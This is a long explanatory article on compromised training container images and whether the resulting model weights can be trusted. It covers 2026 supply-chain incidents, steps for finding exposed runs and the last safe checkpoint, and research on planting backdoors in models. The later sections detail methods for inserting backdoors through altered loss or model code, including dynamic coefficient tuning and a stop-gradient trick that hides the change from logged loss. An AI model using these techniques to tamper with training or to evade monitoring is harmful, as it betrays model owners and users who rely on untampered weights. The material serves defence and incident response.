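# Compromised training containers and whether the resulting model weights can be trusted

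## What a training image is and how it could affect a model

A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and the libraries it needs. A computer can start any number of identical copies from an image, and each running copy is called a container. Many organisations train machine-learning models in containers so that every machine in a cluster runs the same software. An attacker who alters the image, or something used to build it, can therefore reach all of those machines. The training run can then finish without errors and still produce a model with hidden behaviour. People who discover the compromise afterwards have a model that may have taken weeks to train and no obvious way to tell whether the attacker affected what it learned.

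### Layers, tags and digests

Teams usually build an image by writing a Dockerfile, a short list of instructions that a tool such as Docker carries out in order. The result is a stack of layers, each a set of files added, deleted or changed. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* describes a Python application whose image has five layers. The first holds basic commands and a package manager, the second holds Python and its installer pip, the third lists the libraries the application needs, the fourth contains those libraries, and the fifth contains the application's own code. When a container starts, the machine combines the layers into a single view of the file system and gives the container its own directory to write in, so the layers themselves don't change. Several images can share their lower layers, which saves storage but also means that one bad layer can be part of many images.

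The lower layers usually come from a base image that somebody else built. For deep learning, the supplier is often NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) on which much of this training runs. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, recommends NVIDIA's image for PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, as a good starting point for most applications. NVIDIA releases a new version every month. According to NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* and *CUDA DL Release 26.04*, the April 2026 version contains the Ubuntu operating system, Python, PyTorch and many libraries for arithmetic, data loading and communication between GPUs. A team's own training code is a thin layer on top. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) starts from the premise that the operator of a typical training pipeline did not write much of the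 code in it.

Machines download images from a registry, a server that lists each image under a name and usually a tag, such as "latest" or "3.21". The publisher can later point the same tag at a different image. In an example from Docker's *Building best practices*, a Dockerfile specifies version 3.21 of Alpine, a small Linux system. The tag points to 3.21.1 at first but may point to 3.21.4 three months later, so the same Dockerfile can produce a different build.

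A digest cannot move in this way, because it is calculated from the image's contents. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which maintains the common standard for images, defines a digest as a collision-resistant hash of the bytes. The hash function, normally SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. The parts of an image refer to one another by digest, so changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's digest, the list of layers, and the digest of the whole image. Anyone who has the digest from a trustworthy source can check a downloaded copy by recomputing it. A match shows that the copy is the same image, but not that the image is safe, because a malicious image also has a valid digest.

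Docker suggests pinning the base image by writing its digest into the Dockerfile. Pinning is somewhat tedious and stops automatic security fixes, which helps explain why teams skip it. It also doesn't fix the versions of packages installed on top of the base image. An instruction that installs a library without naming a version gets whatever the package server offers that day, and a rebuild with Docker's cache turned off downloads every package again. NVIDIA's image includes a file that holds NVIDIA's own Python packages to the versions it used, but the file doesn't affect packages a team adds that aren't listed there.

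The image behind a name can also change from one container start to the next. Many clusters use Kubernetes to start and supervise containers. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, if a job sets no download policy and gives either the tag "latest" or no tag, the cluster looks up the image again at every start. With any other tag, the cluster by default uses a copy already on the machine if there is one, so machines with an old copy and machines without one can run different code under the same name. A training run that crashes and restarts may therefore continue with different software, and the change will not appear in the training script.

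### One training step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over many thousands of steps. PyTorch's tutorial *Optimizing Model Parameters* shows a basic version of this training loop, and an image like NVIDIA's contains software for every part of it.

1. PyTorch's DataLoader fetches the next batch of examples, 64 images at a time in the tutorial. Some teams use DALI, NVIDIA's own data-loading library.
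2. The model code turns the batch into predictions. PyTorch passes the heavy arithmetic down to other libraries: cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for standard neural-network operations, and Transformer Engine for models of the Transformer type, which includes most language models.
3. A loss function compares the predictions with the right answers and returns one number, the loss, which is larger the worse the predictions are. PyTorch supplies standard loss functions, but large codebases often wrap them in their own. In the popular transformers library, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the loss calculation inside the code of each model.
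4. PyTorch works backwards through the calculation to obtain the gradients, which tell for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. When many GPUs share the work, NVIDIA's communication library NCCL carries the numbers between them.
5. The optimizer, also part of PyTorch, uses the gradients to change the weights. For the simplest optimizer the rule is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta g$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradients and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the change and is 0.001 in the tutorial.
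6. At intervals, not at every step, PyTorch's save function writes a checkpoint to storage: a saved copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state. PyTorch advises saving both, because many optimizers keep running totals that they need in order to resume where they stopped.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an alteration at step 500 carries into step 501 and can persist to the end of the run.

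The script that a team writes and reviews may do little more than connect these parts, while the libraries do the calculations. For example, NVIDIA's April 2026 image shipped with version 2.14 of Transformer Engine, which had a bug that could give wrong and inconsistent results when a model with bias terms trained in MXFP8, a compact number format. NVIDIA lists the bug as a known issue and tells users to upgrade to 2.14.1. The bug could affect a training run without any change to the training script. A malicious library could do the same deliberately, and it need not be one of the libraries that train the model, because any library that a Python program loads can replace functions in another.

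### Backdoors and ordinary scores

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor in terms of two tasks that the same weights perform. The backdoored model $\theta^*$ gives the correct answer on an ordinary input $x$, so $\theta^*(x) = y$, but gives the attacker's answer on an input $x^*$ that contains the trigger, so $\theta^*(x^*) = y^*$.

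They then built such models by altering only the code that computes the loss. In one experiment they trained a small image classifier on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels, and the hidden behaviour was to label any picture containing it "hen". The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 65.3% both with and without the backdoor. The backdoor raised the share of pictures with the pattern that the model labelled "hen" from 0% to 99%.

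A backdoor can work on inputs the attacker has not tampered with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it label as positive any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood. The backdoor worked 98% of the time, while accuracy on the normal test went from 91.4% to 91.3%. A backdoor can also switch a model to a different task. A third model counted the faces in a photograph, but changing a single pixel made it identify four particular people instead, with 62% accuracy. Its accuracy at counting fell by less than half a percentage point.

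The scores barely moved because a benchmark reports an average over its test examples, and a backdoor can lower that average by no more than the share of examples that contain the trigger. The film test had 5,000 reviews. If ten of them had named Ed Wood, and the backdoor had turned ten right answers into wrong ones, accuracy would have dropped by 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy ordinarily varies by more than this between runs. In a further set of runs on the same task, it ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. If no test example contains the trigger, the test does not measure the hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the early research, draws the same conclusion about accuracy on held-out data. The models in these experiments were tiny compared with current language models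 (the film-review model had 82 million weights), so the percentages may not carry over, but the limit on how far a backdoor can lower the average applies to models of any size.

A normal loss curve is even weaker evidence than a benchmark result. The PyTorch tutorial prints the loss every hundred batches, and people plot such figures to see whether training is going well. The figures measure how the model does on the examples in the training batches, so, like a benchmark, they don't show how it behaves on other inputs. They are also produced by the software under suspicion, and code that can change the loss from which PyTorch computes gradients can also write a normal-looking figure to the log. Repeating a benchmark on clean machines avoids this risk of false reporting, but it still tests the model only on the benchmark's examples.

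The code's own tests may not help much either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular PyTorch repositories and found that the tests checked the shape of the loss (its dimensions as an array of numbers) but not its value.

A team whose model scores as expected can be fairly sure that nobody has damaged its general performance. An attack that wrecked the model or scrambled its weights at random would normally lower its accuracy, and Gao and colleagues use that drop to distinguish such sabotage from backdoors.

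### Three kinds of harm

A compromised image can do damage without touching the weights. A training container often holds credentials, such as keys to the storage for data and checkpoints, to the registry, or to the service that logs the run. A malicious library can read these keys and send them to an attacker. The remedy is to revoke the keys and check whether the attacker used them. The theft itself does not change the model, but a key with write access to storage lets the attacker replace a checkpoint later, from another machine, even after the malicious library is gone.

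Altered weights are a more lasting problem. Once the training run has saved them, deleting the image or moving the checkpoint to a clean machine does not remove the alteration. Any model later trained from that checkpoint also starts with the alteration.

The weights can also be intact while the software that runs them is compromised. The same image, or another built on the same base, may serve the model to users or run its benchmarks, and altered code there can change inputs before they reach the model or answers before they are returned. The digest of the weights file stays the same. This is easy to fix by running the same file on clean software, but it can be confused with the previous case. Someone who sees strange answers from a compromised server may throw away a sound model, and someone who tests a backdoored model on a compromised server may get reassuring answers that came from the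 altered code. Testing on an independent stack, meaning software built from separately obtained sources on machines that the suspected attacker did not reach, avoids both mistakes.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a model for 20,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. Shortly after the checkpoint at step 12,000, a machine fails and the run stops. The job identifies its image by the tag "latest". Since the run began, a colleague has rebuilt that image for unrelated reasons, and the rebuild included a new release of a library to which an attacker had added malicious code. When the job restarts, the cluster downloads the rebuilt image, loads the checkpoint from step 12,000 and resumes training. The loss continues to fall, and the finished model scores about as well as the team had hoped.

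The exposed steps are 12,001 to 20,000, when the compromised image was in use. These 8,000 steps are 40% of the run. The original image wrote twelve checkpoints, the last at step 12,000, and the rebuilt image wrote eight, from step 13,000 to the final weights at step 20,000. The twelve earlier checkpoints are outside the exposure only if nothing in the new container, and nobody with keys stolen from it, could overwrite them. When the team learns about the library some weeks later, it knows that the malicious code was present for those 8,000 steps, but not whether the code stole keys, changed the weights or ran at all.

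## Finding out which training runs were exposed

The team in the example has learned that a library in its rebuilt image was malicious. Before it can judge any weights, it needs to know which of its runs used the library and which saved files the attacker could have changed. The search goes in this order:

1. Identify the bad component: its exact name, versions and file hashes, when people could download it, and what it did.
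2. List the digest of every image that contains the component, and of every image that came from a machine running it.
3. List every job that started a container from one of those digests, or that installed the component after starting.
4. List everything those jobs could write to, including anything they could reach with credentials they held.
5. Mark the last checkpoint that was out of their reach.

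Between March and October 2026, attackers compromised several packages and images that AI teams use. The published accounts give real versions, times and payloads for each step, and show some mistakes that are easy to make.

### Identifying the component

On 30 April 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public server from which pip downloads packages by default. PyTorch Lightning is a framework that supplies a ready-made training loop. In Lightning AI's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the maintainers confirmed that both versions were compromised and told users to go back to 2.6.1.

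The attacker left the Lightning framework working and added a few lines to the file that Python runs when a program imports it. According to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), those lines start a background process that downloads Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and uses it to run an 11-megabyte script that looks for credentials. The process prints nothing. Any training script that uses Lightning has to import it, and a single import is enough to start the process.

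PyPI carries the framework under two names, "lightning" and the older "pytorch-lightning". Snyk found that only "lightning" had malicious releases, and OpenSSF's *Malicious code in lightning (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, supports this. But the machine-readable part of Lightning AI's advisory lists only "pytorch-lightning" version 2.6.3. A scanner that relied on that part of the advisory alone would miss the malicious package. It is safer to search for both names and for the hashes of the malicious files, which Snyk published.

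In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded another package to PyPI under the same name, and pip preferred the PyPI copy. People who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's version, which collected environment variables, SSH keys and other files and sent them out inside DNS queries. Stable releases were unaffected. A list of installed package names would have looked normal on these machines, so a team also needs to know which server each package came from.

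Published accounts disagree on how long the Lightning releases were available, giving either 42 minutes or about 18 hours. Lightning AI's advisory gives no upload or removal time, and no timeline from PyPI is known. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, says only that the quarantine, PyPI's term for blocking downloads while it investigates, came "within hours". The shorter account fits the other evidence better. Snyk reports that automated scanners caught the releases about 18 minutes after publication, and the first public warning on GitHub came at 13:13 UTC on 30 April. Snyk's article is also dated 30 April and already describes the quarantine, so 18 hours is unlikely unless Snyk added that part later.

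A team doesn't need to resolve this if it searches for the files themselves. If it has only dates, it should assume the longer period.

### Listing the images

Once the team finds the layer that holds the malicious package, it can search the registry for all other images with the same layer digest. This search doesn't find separate builds that installed the same package, so the team also has to check the installed packages in each image. If a later layer replaced the package with a clean version, containers started from the finished image don't run the malicious version, but a build step between the two layers may have run it.

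The attack on LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models, shows how a malicious package can get into container images. An attacker uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI on 24 March 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's official image was not affected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. People who built their own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have got the malicious package, as could people who installed another library that depended on LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched the latest release.

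Version 1.82.8 also included a ".pth" file. Python reads such files each time it starts and can run code in them, so any Python program in the image could trigger the payload, even one that never used LiteLLM.

Sometimes the attacker replaces a whole image. On 22 April 2026, at about 12:35 UTC, someone logged in to Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, with stolen credentials belonging to the security company Checkmarx. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that the attacker pointed five existing tags of Checkmarx's KICS image, including "latest" and "v2.1.20", at malicious content and added two new tags. KICS scans configuration files for security mistakes. The malicious version still did this but also encrypted the scan results, which often contain passwords and keys, and sent them to the attacker.

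A team searching its logs for such an image should search for all of the image's digests. A tag can cover several versions of an image for different types of processor, together with an index that lists them, and the logs may contain either the index's digest or the digest for one version. Docker published three digests for each malicious KICS build: one for the index, one for the amd64 version and one for the arm64 version. Published lists can be incomplete. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) gives an overall digest for one malicious image, Trivy 0.69.5, and digests for three processor types, but none for amd64, the type in most servers.

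A cluster that reuses image copies it already has can keep running a malicious image after the public registry has been fixed. Docker restored the KICS tags but warned users that downloading the clean image does not remove malicious copies from build machines and internal mirrors.

### Images that do not contain the component

An image can be compromised without containing the component the team is looking for. Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that checks images for known vulnerabilities, would rarely be part of a training image, but it often runs on the machines that build images, which usually hold a password for the registry.

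An attacker published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 on 19 March 2026, as a program and as an image. Three days later the attacker uploaded images tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub, with no matching releases in Trivy's code repository. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, found that the tag "latest" pointed to 0.69.6. According to GitHub's advisory, people who referred to a Trivy image by digest were unaffected.

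The same attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs Trivy. Pinning trivy-action to an exact version of its code did not always protect teams, because versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by a movable tag and could still run malicious code.

LiteLLM ran Trivy, the compromised security scanner, in its build system. PyPI traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, and LiteLLM believes this too. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Bitwarden's build system automatically downloaded the malicious "latest" image of KICS, another security scanner, which led to a malicious release of the password manager's command-line tool later that day.

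The list of images therefore needs a second part for images that a build machine produced while running the bad tool and images that machine had permission to overwrite. These may all be sound, but the team can't clear them by searching for Trivy and has to check how each one was built.

### Listing the jobs

The run in the example changed images when it restarted. If the team looks only at the digest from the day the run began, it will conclude that the whole run was clean. The team should list every start and the digest the machine used each time. Kubernetes reports this digest only while it keeps the container's record, so the team may need logs saved elsewhere.

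A job that installs packages after starting may have been exposed even if its container digest is clean. Many start-up scripts call pip, and the digest doesn't cover the packages pip downloads. For these jobs, the best evidence is the installation log.

LiteLLM published a script, contributed by its users, that goes through an organisation's jobs in GitHub's build service and searches their logs for the two bad versions. Anyone who adapts it to another incident should know its limits:

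- It examines jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. If the packages became available at 10:39, as LiteLLM reports, PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes puts the quarantine at 13:11. The default setting then misses the last 27 minutes. LiteLLM's own advice is to check installations until 16:00.
- It skips a job if the log is missing or access is denied, and doesn't count the job as unresolved. The result "No matches found" can therefore mean that the logs have expired.
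- It finds only jobs whose logs contain the package's name and version. A job that started from an image with LiteLLM already inside may never have printed them.

The periods below are when people could download each component.

| Component | Malicious versions or tags | Available in 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy program and image | 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to about 21:42 (GitHub) |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | 0.69.5, 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 to about 01:40 on 23 March (GitHub) |
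| LiteLLM | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39, for about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) |
| Checkmarx KICS images | Five moved tags, two new ones | 22 April, from about 12:35; end not stated (Docker) |
| PyTorch Lightning ("lightning") | 2.6.2, 2.6.3 | 30 April; duration disputed |

These times help to find builds and installations, but they don't show when training jobs were exposed, because a team that built an image with Lightning 2.6.3 on 30 April could have kept starting jobs from it for months.

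It also helps to know whether the malicious code ran. Costa found that the Lightning loader stores its copy of Bun in a hidden folder inside the installed package, so the presence of that folder shows that the loader ran. A missing folder is weaker evidence that it didn't, because files that a container writes inside itself are usually deleted with the container. Network logs may still show the download of Bun.

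### Listing what the jobs could write to

The payloads in these incidents went beyond the obvious places, which are the storage folders attached to the job and any service for which it had a key. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) lists more than 50 places that the Trivy malware searched, including those that held SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and Docker registry passwords. The Lightning payload also queried the internal addresses from which cloud machines obtain temporary credentials. A job could therefore expose permissions that belonged to its machine and did not appear in the job's own settings.

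An attacker with these credentials can replace old checkpoints and interfere with later training runs. A registry password lets the attacker point the tag that the next run will use to a new image, as the Trivy and KICS attackers did with public images. A Kubernetes token may let the attacker start jobs or change the image of a planned job.

Access to the code repository is just as useful to an attacker, who can then change the training script or the Dockerfile. Snyk found that the Lightning payload automatically added files to victims' repositories, including one with instructions for GitHub's build service. It made these changes under a name chosen to make them look like the work of the AI coding tool Claude Code.

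The period in which the attacker could change files ends only when the team has revoked every exposed key, which Trivy's maintainers found hard to do. Attackers first stole a token from the project in late February. The maintainers disclosed this on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to GitHub's advisory, the attacker could have used a key that still worked to read the new ones as the maintainers issued them over several days. The attacker came back on 19 March and again on 22 March.

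Attackers don't need a stolen password to get into some registries. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes in case AML.CS0028 how researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write as well as read, and the images in them held more than 1,000 different AI models. The case demonstrates what an attacker could do and has no known victim. If a team's registry let outsiders write to it, the list of exposed jobs has to include every job that used an image from it by tag while it was open.

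### Marking the last safe checkpoint

In the example, the checkpoint from step 12,000 may not be safe, even though it was the last one the clean container wrote. The restarted job read that file to resume training and saved its own checkpoints in the same storage. If it had ordinary write access there, it could have replaced that file and the eleven earlier checkpoints with altered weights under the same names.

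This kind of write access is common because many training programs need it to delete old checkpoints and save space. The team therefore has to find out what access the storage allowed.

If the storage let jobs add files but not change or delete them, and the job had no key that could lift this rule, the job could not have altered checkpoint 12,000. If the storage keeps every earlier version of a file and the job could not delete those versions, the team can recover the version written before the restart.

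A checkpoint digest also shows whether the checkpoint was replaced, provided the digest was calculated before the restart and stored where the job could not write. A digest stored beside the checkpoint is much weaker evidence, because whoever replaced the checkpoint could have replaced the digest too.

The date on the file is poor evidence, because on many file systems a program that can rewrite a file can also set its date. According to Aqua Security, the Trivy attacker did something similar by copying the original author, dates and description into each forged version of trivy-action, so that the history looked normal at a glance. A log written by the storage service itself is better evidence, provided that neither the job nor anyone with the stolen keys could alter it.

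Suppose the team finds that the job could overwrite everything in its folder, and nobody kept a digest. But before the restart, a colleague had copied the checkpoint from step 10,000 to a separate account, and neither the job nor its machine had keys to that account. That copy is the last safe checkpoint. The team would have to repeat 10,000 steps to get back to where it was, although only 8,000 of them ran on the compromised image. If no such copy exists, the team has no checkpoint that it can call safe on this evidence, and it can either test the weights or start again.

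The team must also rule out checkpoint changes made after the run. Anyone with a stolen storage key could have changed a checkpoint during the weeks before the team learned of the malicious library. Comparing the checkpoint with a digest from before the restart would also detect changes from this period. A check of what the job could write to covers this period only if it includes what the stolen keys could write to.

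### Whether any such attack has altered weights

There is no publicly known case of a compromised training image altering a model's weights. The payloads reported in the 2026 package incidents stole credentials, and some used those credentials to spread.

For Lightning, there is fairly direct evidence that the attacker did not alter the training code. Costa compared the clean release 2.6.1 with the malicious 2.6.3 and attributed four file changes to the attacker: the loader, the two files it runs, and a packaging change that includes them. None of these changed how Lightning trains a model. The other 28 modified files came from ordinary development in the three months between the releases. A team that ran 2.6.3 therefore has good reason to think that the library's own training code worked as its developers intended, and should worry more about stolen keys.

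Some payloads also let the attacker run further code. The malicious Trivy program, when it ran outside GitHub's build service, installed a small program that regularly checked a remote address for code to download and run. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker took over LiteLLM's release pipeline on 21 October and published a version that steals credentials and loads tools for running commands remotely, this time to the project's Docker registry as well as to PyPI. With tools like these, the attacker can decide later what to do on a machine, so the contents of the original package don't show everything that could have happened there.

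The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Responders in these incidents were looking for stolen keys and malicious files, and their published advice is about finding those. A training run with altered weights could have finished normally and scored well, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored models did, so its owners would have had no obvious reason to report anything.

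## How altered training code puts a backdoor into weights

In experiments, researchers have put backdoors into weights by altering the training code. An attacker who hides code in a container image writes it before training starts, without knowing who will run it or on what data, and may never see the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2020 that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor by changing only the function that computes the loss. They called the attack "blind" because the attacker sees neither the data nor the model.

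### Adding a second task to the loss

The blind attacker has to know what kind of task the model will learn, which architectures people use for it, and roughly what the data looks like. (A white pixel, for example, makes a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.) The altered function receives the model, the current batch and the right answers, as any loss function does. It then does the following:

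1. It computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m = L(\theta(x), y)$, where $L$ compares the model's predictions on the batch $x$ with the right answers $y$.
2. It makes new examples that contain the trigger, $x^* = \mu(x)$, and gives them the attacker's answers, $y^* = \nu(y)$. In the ImageNet experiment, $\mu$ painted a pattern on the picture and $\nu$ always returned "hen". For film reviews, $\mu$ replaced a random part of the text with "Ed Wood" and $\nu$ returned "positive".
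3. It computes a backdoor loss on these examples, $\ell_{m^*} = L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$.
4. It returns the weighted sum $\ell = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$.

PyTorch computes gradients from this sum, and the unaltered optimizer applies them. With the simplest optimizer, the update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,(\alpha_0 g_m + \alpha_1 g_{m^*}),$$

where $g_m$ and $g_{m^*}$ are the gradients of the two losses. Each attacked step therefore trains the model on both tasks. The examples with the trigger exist only in memory, so a later search of the stored dataset would not find them.

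### Setting the coefficients

The two tasks conflict because they require different answers for a picture that contains the trigger. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. If it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls and someone may notice. An attacker who ran the training could try several values, but a blind attacker has to write the code in advance, and good values depend on the model and the data.

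Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the malicious code calculate the coefficients during training, using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). The code computes the two gradients separately and chooses the coefficients that make their weighted sum as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1} \left\| \alpha_0 g_m + \alpha_1 g_{m^*} \right\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1 \text{ and } \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0.$$

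Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the ordinary task and 3 for the backdoor. Equal coefficients would make the backdoor loss fall nine times as fast as the ordinary loss. MGDA sets the coefficients to 0.9 for the ordinary task and 0.1 for the backdoor, so a small step lowers both losses by the same amount. The code repeats the calculation as the gradients change, so the attacker doesn't have to predict them.

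They compared this with fixed coefficients on a model that reads two-digit numbers from pictures. One trigger made the model multiply the two digits, and another made it add them.

| Loss calculation | Reads the number correctly | Multiplies on trigger | Adds on trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed coefficients, one third each | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

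MGDA did better on all three tasks, but fixed coefficients also produced two working backdoors and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put MGDA's advantage on the ordinary task at 3% or more, but these figures differ by only 1.6 points. Fixed coefficients would be risky for an attacker who can't test them, but someone who finds crude loss-altering code in an image shouldn't assume that it failed.

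The code also has to work with model parts that its author has not seen. Many image models use batch normalization, which keeps running statistics on each batch, and a batch where every picture is labeled "hen" can distort those statistics. The attack code can check for batch normalization and, if it is present, add the trigger to only some of the pictures.

### Attacking only part of a run

In the ImageNet model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained from scratch, the malicious code did nothing until the loss fell below 2. They chose this value so that the attack would start after the second cut in the learning rate, which came after 60 of the 90 passes through the data. Running the attack for the last third of training was enough to reach the 99% success rate. They also wrote a version that needs no preset value and starts when the loss curve flattens.

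Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, also worked. The experiment started with a ready-made image model with 69.1% accuracy and trained it for five more passes over ImageNet with the altered loss. Accuracy stayed at 69.1% with the nine-pixel trigger, and fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a toy Android figure as the trigger. All three backdoors worked 99% of the time. This shows that clean early training doesn't protect the final weights, which matters for a run like the invented one, where a clean container image did the first 12,000 steps. But five passes at the batch size used are about 50,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how short an exposure can be.

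The attack slows training because each attacked step adds one forward pass, which computes predictions, and two backward passes, which compute gradients, to the usual one of each. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, an attacked step takes around 2.7 times as long as a normal one. Attacking one step in ten would lengthen the whole run by about 17%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the film reviews to test a version that needed less computation. It altered one batch in ten and replaced half the reviews in that batch. With 10,000 training reviews, this means about 500 altered reviews in each pass through the data.

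A team that has run the same job many times on the same machines might notice the extra time or memory. Without those earlier runs, the figures are hard to interpret because both depend heavily on hardware and batch size. Tests of the finished model didn't help, because the attack evaded the backdoor defences of its time.

### Checking the computation graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that looks for the extra forward pass. PyTorch records the operations that lead from the model's inputs to the loss in a computation graph, which it works back through to find the gradients. When malicious code runs the model a second time, on the examples with the trigger, the graph gains a second branch.

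In this scheme, an expert builds the graph from clean code, checks it and signs it. The training program then compares its own graph with the signed one at every step, because a backdoor can work well even if the code attacks only some steps. The two graphs must match exactly. Counting the loss functions in the graph would not be enough, because malicious code can do the same arithmetic without calling them.

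The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the signed graph. The first assumption fails for a compromised image, because an attacker who can alter any library in the image can also alter the code that reports or compares the graph. Someone who learns of the compromise after the run may also have no graphs to check, because PyTorch normally discards each one after its step.

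The check also covers only the operations, not the data. If the data loader pasted the trigger onto some pictures and changed their labels, the graph would look exactly as it should.

A team can still use the idea in an investigation by running some training steps in the suspect container image on an isolated machine and comparing the graphs with those from clean software of the same versions. An unexplained extra branch would be strong evidence of tampering. A match would be much weaker evidence, since malicious code may attack only at certain steps, as it did on ImageNet.

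### Replacing functions from another library

The attacker can change the loss function without editing the file that contains it. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) examines how one Python package can interfere with another. All packages in a Python program share the same memory, and Python does little to keep them apart. In the paper's simplest example, a malicious package imports PyTorch when it starts and sets PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0, which affects every later reference to that value in the program. A package can replace a function in the same way. The replacement can also change the local variables of a function that calls it.

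Many packages have this access. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for the transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a widely used HTTP library.

Most of their examples target a finished model in use. In one, the malicious package replaces the function that runs an image model with one that returns the attacker's answer for pictures with certain pixel values. They published short pieces of code but no success rates. Attacks of this kind leave the weights intact, but the same method could replace a loss function during training and so carry out the blind attack. Neither group tested this combination, but there is no obvious technical obstacle.

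PyTorch's files on disk would not change, so comparing them with the official release would show no difference. Conventional scanners look for network connections and unusual system calls, and the malicious code needs neither. The evidence is in the source of the package that makes the replacement, or in a compiled file if the attacker wants to make the code harder to read.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz recommend searching the source of every dependency for code that overwrites variables in another package. Packages rarely do this, so someone who understands attacks on machine learning can examine each case. The researchers consider it infeasible to check the loaded code against trusted digests during the run instead. A package that can overwrite PyTorch's functions could presumably overwrite the checking function too.

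### Changing the gradients but not the loss

In the blind attack, the altered function returns a different loss than the team intended, so the logged loss may look odd unless the attacker falsifies it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the returned loss correct while still changing what the model learns.

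They altered the model code, the Python file that defines a model's layers and how data passes through them. Publishers often supply this file with the weights. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, require users to run such a file. An attacker who compromised a container image could alter the image's copy of the model code in the same way.

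The attack makes a language model memorise passwords and keys in a company's fine-tuning data, so that the attacker can later get them by asking the deployed model:

1. The code looks for secrets among the tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. One rule looks for a token such as "_key" with an equals sign no more than four tokens away.
2. It gives each secret an identifier and makes up a training example in which a query with that identifier leads to the secret. The answer includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model has invented.
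3. It trains the model on these examples alongside the normal ones and repeats each of them over several steps.

Li and colleagues hid the third step by returning this loss:

$$\ell_{\text{return}} = \ell_m + \big(\ell_s - \operatorname{sg}(\ell_s)\big).$$

$\ell_s$ is the loss on the attacker's examples. The function $\operatorname{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves a number's value unchanged but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when computing gradients. If $\ell_m$ is 2.1 and $\ell_s$ is 5.0, the returned loss is $2.1 + (5.0 - 5.0) = 2.1$, the same as an unaltered training program would return for the same weights. Even an unaltered logging program would therefore record 2.1. However, the gradient is $g_m + g_s$, because PyTorch treats only the second copy of $\ell_s$ as a constant.

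The attack can still alter the loss curve over time, because it changes the weights and later losses depend on them. In the experiments, the curve stayed close to that of an unattacked run.

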